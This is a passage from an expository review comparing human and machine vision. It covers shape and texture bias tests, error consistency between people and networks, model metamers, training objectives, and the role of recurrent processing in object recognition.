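Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue in ordinary photographs, instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted the overall shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as a dog's ear or muzzle. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people saw each picture for 200 ms and chose from a list of names instead of icons. The table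 gives accuracy as a share of what each observer achieved on the original photographs.

| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
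| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on pictures with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |
| MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy when images were cut into small pieces and shuffled. A network that used only texture should still recognize most of these images, because each piece of a dog still contains fur. Burgert and colleagues concluded that networks like ResNet-50 depend mainly on local shape. Newer training methods greatly reduced this dependence in ResNet-50 without changing its basic design, and CLIP came close to the human results in every column.

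Comparing one column of the table with another is risky, though, because Burgert and colleagues did not weaken the cues equally. By their measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling on the fine grid left only about 18% of the shape. The standard ResNet-50 might have lost much more than a fifth of its accuracy if the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffling removed shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce cues without eliminating them, that shuffling creates artificial edges between pieces, and that some of the newer networks had trained on photographs with missing patches, which may have prepared them for this test.

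Comparing observers within a column is safer, because people and networks saw the same pictures. When texture was reduced, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost 20%. The study therefore supports a weaker claim than its title makes. It gives good reason to doubt that such a network relies mainly on texture, but the network still depends on texture more than people do.

### Pictures that people cannot agree on

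Kim and colleagues tested whether people can recognise both cues in the original pictures. A keyboard covered in elephant skin, for example, looks like elephant skin and hardly like a keyboard. They asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when people agree no more than by chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. This casts doubt on the human score of 95.9%, since people may have chosen the shape partly because they could not identify the texture.

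How networks were scored also affected the result. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 labels, but researchers usually count only a restricted list, the categories in the test. If a network's best guess is "rabbit" and its next is "cat", and rabbits are not in the test, its answer counts as "cat". *The Shape of Events* (2026) still scores its networks this way. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, convolutional networks averaged 4% for shape and 21% for texture with all labels allowed, but 20% and 30% with the restricted list. On these averages, the shape bias would be 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted list.

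Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. It has 6,000 pictures in 20 categories, half of which people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and half mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Each picture presents one cue with as little of the other as possible. Agreement among people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. To score a network, the researchers find the rank *r* of the correct label among all its guesses and average the reciprocal over *N* pictures:

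sensitivity = (1/*N*) × Σ*ᵢ* 1/*rᵢ*

A correct first guess scores 1, a correct second guess 1/2, and a correct hundredth guess 1/100. The researchers calculate sensitivity to shape and to texture separately, so a network that recognises little of either gets two low scores. They can also find the network's preference by dividing one sensitivity by the sum of both.

With this method, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, so it favoured neither cue, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures. Adversarial training, which makes networks harder to fool with small changes, raised the shape preference on the original pictures but had no significant effect on the new ones, and it did not make networks more sensitive to either cue. When Kim and colleagues progressively reduced the precision of networks' stored numbers from 32 bits to 2, the networks became less accurate, yet their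 shape preference on the original test rose. REFINED-BIAS showed that they were losing sensitivity to both shape and texture.

The new test has its own problems. Kim and colleagues chose categories in which one cue is especially informative, such as shape for hourglasses and texture for strawberries, so a network's measured preference depends on how well it recognises those particular categories. Convolutional networks still gave the right answer more often for texture (63%) than for shape (46%). The two cues never conflict in the same picture, so the test measures what a network can recognise from each cue alone, and a network might still favour texture when both are present. Kim and colleagues also judged the test partly by whether training methods had the effects they expected, which makes it less convincing as a check on those expectations. They acknowledge that their shape pictures may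 not capture three-dimensional form and that their texture pictures still contain some hints of shape.

### Whether networks use shape as people do

A network can score well on shape by recognising an ear or a wheel, even if it is insensitive to how the parts fit together. Baker and Elder tested this sensitivity in 2022 by cutting silhouettes in half horizontally, flipping the lower half from left to right and rejoining the halves. A dog's silhouette altered this way keeps its head and legs, but they point in opposite directions. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, cite this work among the evidence that networks rely on local shortcuts. They also note that flipping does not change a symmetrical object, and that a black silhouette can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

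Doshi and colleagues designed a stricter test using pictures made of 16 square pieces, which show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. An image generator made the pictures by turning noise into an image in many small steps. At each step, it estimated how to make each arrangement look more like its target animal, then combined the two changes. Because both pictures contain exactly the same pieces, a network cannot tell them apart using only a list of the textures and small parts present.

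A network gets credit only if it recognises both pictures in a pair:

configural shape score = pairs with both pictures correct / all pairs

With nine categories, guessing would succeed on about 1 pair in 81. Among the 86 models, the best approached human performance and the worst showed little or no sensitivity to arrangement. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not explain the difference. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6% on the anagrams, while SigLIP, a transformer of similar design trained to match pictures with text, scored 77.8%. Their ImageNet accuracies were almost the same, at 76.4% and 75.0%. SigLIP was also trained on a different and much larger set of pictures, so this comparison cannot show that language caused its higher score.

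Shape bias was a poor predictor of the anagram score. Training on repainted photographs raised shape bias considerably but had little effect on the anagram score, and stronger adversarial training raised shape bias without improving the anagram score at all. Across all the models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64, so each accounted for about 41% of the variation in the other. Much of the increase in shape bias apparently came from a weaker response to texture, or better use of local outlines, rather than better perception of whole objects.

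Doshi and colleagues also tested how one successful model, DINOv2, recognises the arrangements. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained without labels, and it scored 61.1%. Its score fell sharply when they let each patch exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, especially in the middle layers. When they blocked those nearby exchanges and allowed only distant ones, the score hardly changed. DINOv2 therefore needs to compare distant parts of the picture. Such comparisons are suited to recognising an arrangement, but the model and people could score similarly and still combine the parts differently. All the anagrams were computer-generated paintings of a few kinds of object, and networks might do better or worse with photographs.

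The human visual cortex may still represent texture even though people prefer to identify objects by shape. Geirhos and colleagues cite research by Laskar and colleagues, and by Long and Konkle, which suggests that convolutional networks predict activity along the human ventral stream largely because they represent texture in a similar way, and much less because they represent outlines similarly. If so, a texture-biased network could predict the texture-related part of the brain's response well, and people would need further processing, or a different way of using the same signals, to identify an object by its shape rather than its texture.

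### Architecture, training or test

Sawada and colleagues still describe texture bias as inherent to convolution. The strongest evidence against this comes from experiments that keep the architecture fixed. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from about 20% to 62% when it was trained with ordinary photographic distortions, and to 81% when it was trained on repainted photographs. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 from scratch on other kinds of images. Compared with networks trained on everyday photographs, those trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. Both relied less on local shape. This makes sense, because colour can help diagnose a skin condition, and a field seen from above is mostly texture.

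Architecture still has some influence. A network that sees only 9 by 9 pixels at a time cannot learn the arrangement of a whole object, whatever its training. Some newer convolutional networks, such as MobileNetV3, also still depended heavily on local shape, although differences in training may partly explain this. But texture bias came mainly from training, and the original test exaggerated it by using unclear pictures and a score that does not separate better use of shape from worse use of texture. On this evidence, networks and people differ in degree in their reliance on texture. Networks also vary widely in their sensitivity to the arrangement of parts, and the best come close to people, so this sensitivity does not yet support a difference in kind either.

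It is less clear whether people begin with texture and use shape only later, as they might if human and machine vision differ only after the first glance. People in the original test strongly preferred shape after seeing each picture for only 200 ms, with no sign of an early texture stage. But recurrent processing has already begun to change the brain's response by then. Researchers would need to show the anagrams for much less time, followed immediately by a mask, to find out whether people can recognise an arrangement of parts without recurrent processing.

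## Matching answers, differing errors and invariances

A person and a network could each name 80 of 100 photographs correctly but fail on entirely different ones. The person might fail on dark photographs, and the network on those with unusual backgrounds. Because equal scores don't show this difference, researchers also compare which pictures each gets wrong and which changes to a picture leave each one's response the same.

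### Errors on the same pictures

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured how far two observers err on the same images. They counted how often both were right or both were wrong, then allowed for the agreement that would arise by chance. If the observers' accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are unrelated,

chance agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

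κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two observers are each right about 80 of 100 photographs. By chance, both would be right about 64 and both wrong about 4, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which means 10 of each observer's 20 errors are shared. κ would be 1 if they shared all 20 and −0.25 if they shared none.

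The measure records only whether each answer is right, so if a person calls a dog a cat and a network calls it a truck, they count as agreeing. Unequal accuracy also limits the score. If a person is right 60% of the time and a network 90%, κ cannot exceed 0.29, even if the person also fails on every picture the network gets wrong.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied the measure to pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the cat with the skin of an elephant. The average κ was 0.331 between pairs of people, but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people, and 0.080 between AlexNet, a network from 2012, and people. Convolutional networks agreed with one another much more than people did, and κ reached 0.793 between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer one. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or the pictures with conflicting cues.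 On ordinary photographs, their errors were less human-like.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 networks and 17 sets of unusual pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. Ninety people gave 85,120 answers in total, seeing each picture for 200 ms before a mask replaced it. The best networks now matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets.

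The results for errors were more mixed. On five collections, including sketches and silhouettes, more accurate networks also made more human-like errors, but this pattern did not hold on the other 12. The best networks were more accurate than people on those 12, and unequal accuracy limits κ, which may explain part of the gap.

Training on more pictures often helped, but it was not enough on its own to make models err as people do. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was more accurate than people overall but had low error consistency with them. CLIP, trained on 400 million images with captions, came much closer to people. To test whether better labels explained CLIP's results, Geirhos and colleagues used CLIP to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. The ResNet-50 was no more robust to unusual pictures than before.

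The researchers suspected that networks make similar errors because they learn the same shortcuts from the same photographs. As this explanation predicts, two very different networks trained on the same photographs made more similar errors than two networks of the same design trained on different photographs. Similar errors among networks may therefore come mostly from their shared training data rather than from anything common to all machine vision.

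### More accurate, but not more human

Gestalt psychologists study how people group parts of a scene into wholes. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested this grouping in 45 models, using pictures and human answers from earlier studies. Fifteen were image encoders and 30 were vision-language models that answered in text.

One task was to recognise an object from its black silhouette. In two others, a model had to pick the odd one out of three colours or three objects, and researchers compared its choice with people's. A fourth task was to count the groups of differently coloured points in a chart. The researchers could compare errors only on the silhouette task, because it was the only one for which they had both a correct answer and the separate answers of ten people.

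The models beat people's average accuracy on silhouettes, 71.9%, in 34 of 45 cases. Only four of those 34 reached the average κ between two people, 0.489. The median κ of the other 30 was 78% of that value. The table shows some of the results. For the last two tasks, it gives agreement as the share of choices that matched people's.

| Observer | Silhouettes: accuracy | Silhouettes: κ with people | Odd colour: agreement | Odd object: agreement |
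|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 | – | 86.3% |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 | 50.8% | 49.8% |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 | 51.7% | 45.6% |
| DINOv2 | 80.0% | 0.441 | 70.0% | 43.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model built on CLIP | 70.0% | 0.452 | 35.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 | 76.7% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 | 54.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 | 35.0% | 41.2% |
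| Always choosing the most common position | – | – | 35% | 39% |

SigLIP was more accurate than CLIP on silhouettes, but its errors resembled people's less. Its higher accuracy does not explain this, because two observers with the accuracies of SigLIP and the average person could still reach a κ of 0.66. Newer models were not always more human-like either, as the two versions of Claude Opus show.

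Models also ranked differently from task to task. The correlation between rankings on two tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most human-like errors on silhouettes, but on the odd-object task it did barely better than a model that always picks the same position. A single score for how human-like a model's vision is would hide these differences between tasks.

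The test used only 80 silhouettes, so many differences between individual models are uncertain. κ between pairs of people also ranged widely, from 0.150 to 0.812. People saw each silhouette for only 200 ms, so their accuracy is not the limit of what human vision can do. The pictures and answers were already public, so some models may have been trained on them.

The odd-one-out tasks also tested encoders and vision-language models differently. The encoders received the three pictures separately, and the researchers calculated which two produced the most similar activations. The vision-language models had to read numbers in a combined picture and reply with one of them. The small open vision-language models did no better than chance on objects, although encoders of the kind they contain did better. An encoder may represent a grouping that the language model's answer fails to reflect, as in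 Firestone's distinction between competence and performance.

### Images that produce the same activations

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same colour to a person. Researchers call such physically different but indistinguishable stimuli metamers, and use them to find out what a sensory system ignores. A system is invariant to a change if its response stays the same. Someone who recognises a dog in both sunlight and shade is invariant to lighting, at least when recognising the dog.

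Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to networks. A model metamer is a synthetic image that produces nearly the same activations in a network layer as a given natural image. To make one, they recorded the layer's activations *A* for a photograph. They then started from random noise *x* and calculated

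distance = ‖*A*(*x*) − *A*(photograph)‖

with a correction for the overall size of the activations. They used the gradient to adjust the pixels repeatedly until the activations nearly matched. Unlike with an adversarial image, the network's response stays the same, and the picture can change in any way that allows this.

If two images produce the same activations in one layer of a feedforward network, they also do so in every later layer, and the network gives them the same label. Their activations in earlier layers may still differ. Feather and colleagues accepted an image as a metamer of a photograph only if the network gave both the same label and their activations matched far more closely than those of two randomly chosen images.

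People then saw a metamer or a natural image, followed by a noise mask, and chose one of 16 categories. If a network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise a dog, people should see a dog in its metamer of a dog photograph. The researchers didn't ask whether the metamer looked identical to the photograph, because people may notice differences that don't matter for recognising the object.

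Metamers from early layers were easy to recognise, mostly because they closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition fell for metamers from later layers and was near chance for those from the last layers, many of which looked like coloured noise. This happened in all ten standard networks that the researchers tested first, including five trained on larger collections, and in networks trained without labels. Training on repainted photographs, which raises shape bias, made no difference, so reliance on texture does not explain the result.

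Every version of adversarial training that the researchers tried made metamers from late layers easier for people to recognise, although they were still harder to recognise than natural images. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Favouring smoother images when making a standard network's metamers also improved recognition, but by less.

The benefit does not seem to come from resisting adversarial images in itself. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attack better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted attack equally well, but people recognised the metamers of one much more often, especially those from its middle layers. That version smoothed its signals before reducing their resolution. Feather told MIT News, in *Study* (2023), that the researchers didn't really know why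 adversarial training had such a large effect.

Other networks also usually failed to recognise metamers generated from a standard network's late layers. Across 219 layers from many networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were mostly those that people recognised. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from invariances specific to each network, rather than from a general difference between machines and people. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these invariances, because it made the metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise.

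This is compatible with the finding that networks make very similar errors, and with the hypothesis that their representations converge. Those comparisons use recognisable pictures, whereas a metamer can be almost any pattern that produces the right activations. Two networks can group photographs of dogs in much the same way and still respond differently to noise that neither was trained on.

People might have peculiar invariances of their own. Nobody can calculate a person's metamers this way, just as nobody can calculate a brain's gradient. Feather and colleagues argue that recognition does not inevitably produce such invariances, since changes to a network's training or design can reduce them. This is a good reason to expect better models, but it does not show that people have no peculiar invariances. *MAME* describes a method for exploring metamers with feedback from people, which could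 help test this directly.

### Brain prediction and training goals

In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that networks that recognised objects more accurately also better predicted the responses of neurons in the visual cortex. Later comparisons show that neither accuracy nor neural prediction guarantees other kinds of similarity. Three of the first five networks whose metamers Feather and colleagues tested ranked first, second and fourth on Brain-Score at the time, yet people could not recognise the metamers generated from those networks' late layers.

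The researchers then compared 26 networks, taking metamers from the layer that best predicted each brain area. Networks that predicted V4 or the inferior temporal cortex better had slightly more recognisable metamers, but the correlations were not significant after correction for the number of tests. Even with measurement noise, the correlation for the inferior temporal cortex could have reached 0.92, so noise does not explain the result. The networks all had fairly similar scores for predicting brain responses, but their metamers varied widely in recognisability. Accuracy on distorted pictures did not predict recognisable metamers either.

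These results show that a network can have a high brain score despite large differences from human perception. They support Bowers and colleagues' complaint about prediction, using networks trained on ordinary photographs rather than images with specially added patches. They do not show that more accurate networks have become worse at predicting the brain.

The choice of training goal may matter more than further gains in accuracy. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* compared two goals while keeping the design, size and training data the same. A discriminative network learns which label fits a picture, and a generative one learns which pictures are likely. The two goals are parts of a single quantity:

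log *p*(picture, label) = log *p*(label | picture) + log *p*(picture)

The researchers trained 11 versions of a network, each with a different balance between labelling pictures and modelling them. The balance, α, ranged from 0 (labelling alone) to 1 (modelling alone). Networks with intermediate values of α matched people most closely on each of six benchmarks.

The best setting depended on the task. It was about 0.3 for matching which parts of a picture people found informative, about 0.8 for matching how people's answers varied on ambiguous pictures, and 0.5 for matching judgements of gloss. With the design held constant, labelling alone matched people's gloss judgements better than modelling pictures alone. The advantage of learning without labels that Anderson and colleagues described may therefore have come partly from differences in design.

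A network with α at 1 never learns to assign labels, so its poor match with humans on tasks that require them is unsurprising. It is more informative that adding some generative training gave a better match than training on labelling alone, though this may have a simpler cause. Wolff and colleagues (2026), cited in the study, reproduced part of the advantage of generative models by removing fine detail from the pictures given to an ordinary classifier. The mixed networks' errors were also less human-like than those of large image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which had trained on far more varied data.

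Networks can be trained directly on human judgements. Peterson and colleagues trained networks on the full spread of people's answers to each picture, so that a blurry animal might count as 70% cat and 30% dog. Networks can also be trained on similarity judgements. If people pick the truck as the odd one out among a truck, a dog and a wolf, training can move the network's activations for the dog and the wolf closer together. Matching people's judgements on new pictures would show that a network can learn this part of human perception, but not that it arrives at its answers as people do. Those judgements could also no longer serve as an independent test of whether ordinary training leads to human-like vision.

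### Similar errors from different processes

Two computer programs can sort a list by different methods and always produce the same result. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann use this example to explain why similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for two observers to share a strategy. Similar errors may not always be necessary, though, because people who share a strategy may still make mistakes on different pictures when their attention lapses. The level of consistency between people is therefore a better standard than perfect consistency (κ = 1).

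Their own results include two networks that process images differently but hardly differ in their errors. CORnet-S has recurrent connections, and ResNet-50 is feedforward. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the two networks' errors agreed with a κ of 0.711. The κ between CORnet-S and people was only 0.066, so the recurrent connections had not made its errors more like those of people.

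Metamer tests compare activations inside a network at a chosen layer, but not the steps that produced them. A network can also pass easily without doing anything useful. One that merely copied its input would have perfectly recognisable metamers, because only the original photograph would produce the same activations.

Measures that follow a response over time can distinguish systems that make the same errors. For example, CORnet-S captures differences in how long monkeys take to recognise particular objects. A network that always runs for the same number of steps cannot do this in the same way. Most of the human answers in these comparisons came after a 200 ms glimpse, often followed by a mask, so they are weak evidence of how people process a picture when they have time to look.

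## Feedback connections and processing time

When a picture is shown for 200 ms and then replaced by a mask, the brain has little time for feedback. If the picture stays, people can keep processing it even without moving their eyes, whereas a standard network stops after its last layer. If extra layers can make up for the missing feedback connections, feedforward processing differs from human vision only in degree.

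### Turning a loop into layers

Some residual networks have more than a thousand layers, but the ventral stream has only about half a dozen areas. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, suggested that loops explain the mismatch, because an area that acts repeatedly on its own output can do the work of many layers. Each layer of a residual network adds a correction to its input. If all the layers share the same weights, the activity after step *t* is

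*h*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁ + *K*(*h*ₜ₋₁)

where *h*₀ is the activity that the image first produces and *K* is the correction. This equation describes a single layer that receives its own output *T* times. It also describes the equivalent feedforward chain, a stack of *T* layers with identical weights.

Liao and Poggio found that a network with two recurrent stages classified the small images of CIFAR-10 more accurately as they increased the number of steps from 2 to 10. They estimated that each step corresponds to 20 to 50 ms of processing in the brain, so ten steps would take 200 to 500 ms. Accuracy generally fell when every step used the same averages to keep activations within a standard range, so they calculated these averages separately for each step. The steps were therefore not quite identical, and the network's computation depends on which step it is on.

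Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte stress the practical drawbacks of doing without loops. If a stage has a million connections and runs for 20 steps, for example, a brain without loops would need 20 million connections to do the same work. A computer can store the weights once and reuse them, but if the layers are free to differ, it has to learn 20 sets of weights from its training examples. The researchers concede that very large feedforward networks generalise surprisingly well, so learning the extra weights may be less of a problem than it looks.

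The equivalence also requires a fixed number of steps. A system that follows a moving object indefinitely, using each estimate of the object's position to predict the next, would unroll into an endless series of steps. For a still picture, a loop helps only if repeating the same operation brings the system closer to an answer.

### A curve longer than the network can follow

Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte's example of a useful repeated operation is piecing together a contour. A brain can't have a detector for every possible contour because there are too many, but it can use a simple local rule to work out which short edges belong together. Applying the rule once joins the obvious pairs, which then provide context for judging doubtful pairs in later rounds.

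Suppose a network must determine whether two dots lie on the same curve among several tangled ones. It can mark the first dot and spread the mark along its curve by 3 units per step. If the dots are 60 units apart along the curve, the mark needs 60 / 3 = 20 steps to reach the second dot. A network with twelve fixed layers, each performing one step, can spread the mark only 12 × 3 = 36 units, which is 24 units short. A recurrent network can run its one layer for all 20 steps.

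Adding eight layers would also solve the problem, but the larger network would still fail on a curve of 120 units. If marks spread from both dots at once, 12 layers could handle 72 units, but no more. For curves up to any given length, the difference is one of degree, because some feedforward network is deep enough. With this local rule, no single feedforward network can handle curves of every length. A recurrent network could, but only if its step still works when repeated more times than in training and the network can detect when to stop.

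A vision transformer's global attention lets it compare distant patches directly, but the two patches with the dots look the same whether or not one curve joins them. If two curves run side by side, crossing at some places and only coming close at others, whether the dots lie on the same curve depends on whether the number of crossings between them is odd or even. The network therefore has to combine information from the whole route.

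Attention allows a faster method. In the first layer, the token for each piece of curve could store the position of the piece 3 units further on. In the second layer, it could look up the position stored by that piece's token, which is 6 units further on from its own. The reach would double with every layer.

| Length of curve between the dots | Steps needed at 3 units per step | Layers needed if the reach doubles |
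|---|---|---|
| 36 units | 12 | 5 |
| 60 units | 20 | 6 |
| 120 units | 40 | 7 |
| 300 units | 100 | 8 |

Twelve layers could in principle follow a curve of more than 6,000 units this way. The limit is much higher but still fixed, and training is not guaranteed to produce this method. A single patch may also contain pieces of several curves, which the token would have to represent separately.

Feedforward networks can learn to trace contours of limited length. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte report that a network by Linsley and colleagues, which used loops within a layer to learn local rules, was competitive with the best feedforward models on such a task while needing far fewer weights.

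### Spending more time on harder pictures

Freedom to run longer is useful only if a network can tell when it needs more time. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe a recurrent network by Spoerer and colleagues that stops when it is confident enough. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its answer,

*H* = −Σ*ᵢ* *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability it gives to category *i*. If it gives dog and cat 50% each, *H* is 1 bit. If it gives dog 99% and cat 1%, *H* is about 0.08 bits. With a threshold of 0.1 bits, it would stop in the second case and continue in the first.

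The recurrent network finished quickly on many images and took more steps on hard ones. Spoerer and colleagues could trade speed for accuracy by changing the threshold. They compared the network with three similar feedforward networks of different sizes, and it was about as accurate as each one when it used the same number of arithmetic operations on average. One recurrent network could therefore replace several feedforward ones.

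### Pictures that take the brain longer

According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (2025), every feedforward connection in the ventral stream has one or more non-feedforward connections alongside it. But these connections might serve only attention and expectation, for instance by making neurons respond more strongly to red while a monkey looks for berries. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte note that such adjustments would take only one sweep down and one up, so the core of recognition could still be feedforward.

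Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, searched for pictures that need more than that. They showed 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, including bears, cars and chairs, to 88 people and two monkeys. Each picture appeared for 100 ms, and the viewer then chose between the correct object and a wrong one. The researchers picked out 266 "challenge" pictures, which the monkeys recognised much better than AlexNet did, and 149 "control" pictures, which were easy for both.

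They then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex. They trained simple classifiers to identify the object from each 10 ms of the recordings, and noted when the classifiers became as accurate as the monkeys. The median time was 115 ms for control pictures and 145 ms for challenge pictures.

The neurons began responding to both groups at almost the same time, so the delay did not come from a late start. When the researchers equalised simple properties such as contrast, the delay was still about 24 ms. When the monkeys merely watched the pictures, it was about 28 ms, so attention to the task is unlikely to have caused it.

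AlexNet predicted 44% of the explainable variance in the neurons' early responses, at 90 to 110 ms, but less than 20% at 150 to 200 ms. Networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late responses 5.8 percentage points better than networks with eight layers. CORnet, which has only four stages but runs them repeatedly, also predicted them better. These results fit the unrolling argument, because extra layers can perform some of the same computations as feedback. The deeper networks also failed on fewer pictures, and the monkeys' IT cortex took even longer on the ones they still failed on. This pattern favours a difference of degree, though Kar and colleagues describe the deeper networks as only a partial approximation.

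A delay alone cannot prove that loops are involved, since a slower feedforward route could also deliver late information. Kar and colleagues followed each picture with a mask and measured performance using *d′*, which describes how well a viewer tells two options apart, with 0 meaning guessing. Performance was 0.81 lower on challenge pictures than on control pictures when the mask came after 67 ms, but there was no gap when it came after 267 ms.

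In *Fast recurrent processing via ventrolateral prefrontal cortex*, Kar and DiCarlo (2021) used a drug to silence parts of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain. They concluded that the ventral stream needs fast feedback through this area for robust recognition. In MIT News' *Neural pathway crucial to successful rapid object recognition in primates*, Kar said that the images concerned were the ones that feedforward models had solved poorly and that took longer to resolve in IT cortex. The experiment is better evidence for feedback than timing is, because the researchers changed part of the circuit.

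### Signals that travel backwards

Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics*, looked for similar effects in people. Fifteen participants viewed 92 pictures of faces, bodies and objects for 500 ms each while sensors recorded their brains' magnetic fields. The researchers estimated which signals came from early, intermediate and high-level visual areas, and measured how much each area's response differed between every pair of pictures.

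The distinction between living and lifeless things appeared first in the high-level areas, where it peaked at about 160 ms and disappeared by about 200 ms. It then appeared in the intermediate areas, peaking at about 260 ms, and returned more weakly in the high-level ones. The picture was on the screen throughout, so this reverse order would be hard to explain with a single feedforward sweep.

Kietzmann and colleagues then trained networks to reproduce these changing patterns, using 141,000 other pictures, and tested them on the original 92. Some networks were recurrent, with connections within layers and from later layers back to earlier ones. The others were feedforward, except that each unit could build up its own activity over time. The feedforward networks had larger filters, which gave them about as many weights as the recurrent ones. The table shows how closely the average difference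 between pictures in the networks tracked the brain's over time, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Brain areas | Feedforward networks | Recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Intermediate | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| High-level | 0.47 | 0.97 |

The recurrent networks also named more objects correctly, 73.9% against about 64%. But the paper's title goes further than this comparison supports. The networks had similar numbers of weights, but a recurrent network can send a signal through the same weights several times. An unrolled feedforward copy with enough layers would have fitted the brain exactly as well. The result therefore counts only against feedforward networks of similar size, the practical limit van Bergen and Kriegeskorte had in mind.

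Xie and colleagues used masks to disrupt feedback and combined scalp recordings with brain scans. Recurrent processing altered activity first in early visual cortex and later in LOC, an object-selective area. In LOC, it shifted the code from features of medium complexity to more complex ones. The late signals thus seem to reflect further analysis of the image, rather than only a strengthening of the initial response.

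### Objects with most of their parts missing

If human and machine vision diverge after the first feedforward pass, feedback connections should help most with recognizing partly hidden objects. *Beyond core object recognition* (2019) treats ordinary recognition as largely the work of a single feedforward pass, and suggests that recognizing partly hidden objects probably takes more than that.

Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, tested this by showing people randomly chosen parts of 325 animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles. With 35% of an object visible, people named its category correctly 80% of the time. With 10% visible, they were correct 59% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A mask that followed within 100 ms made them much worse at recognising partial objects, but masking affected recognition of whole objects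 only at the shortest viewing times.

Electrodes in the brains of patients with epilepsy recorded responses to the same kind of picture. Signals that distinguished between categories came later for partial objects than for whole ones. In a separate group of 33 people, masking tended to impair recognition most for the pictures with the longest delays. The correlation was only 0.37, but it linked brain signals from single viewings in one group to behaviour in another.

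AlexNet and several deeper networks did worse than people whenever less than 40% of an object was visible. Tang and colleagues then added recurrent connections to one of AlexNet's last layers, so that the layer's activity moved step by step towards the pattern for a stored whole object, with each recovered part helping to recover the next. This restored much of the lost performance.

Tang and colleagues had trained the classifiers for these networks only on whole objects. They defended this by showing that people can recognise partial views of unfamiliar shapes without having seen those shapes covered before. But people have seen many other objects partly hidden, and may have learned from them how to handle missing parts. A feedforward network trained on partial objects might close some of the gap. The experiment is good evidence that the brain uses extra time to complete objects, but weaker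 evidence that a feedforward network could not learn to complete them.

### Whether transformers already repeat themselves

If deep networks approximate loops, neighbouring layers in a trained network might already perform much the same operation. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) found in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* that the layers of vision transformers fall into a few consecutive groups with similar activations. Similar activations can come from different operations, so they tried to replace each group with a single layer that runs several times. They trained the replacement to reproduce the activations of every original layer as well as the final output.

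Replacing the layers of a version of DINOv2 with two repeated layers kept 96% of its original accuracy on ImageNet, and using three kept 98%. Even four repeated layers kept only about 92% of the original score for labelling every region of a scene. Swapping layers within a group preserved accuracy, but swapping them between groups made the network fail.

The repeated layers also received a learned signal specifying which layer to imitate, so they did not behave as a pure loop. Jacobs and colleagues found untrained transformers easier to approximate than trained ones, so some of the repetition comes from the design rather than from learning.

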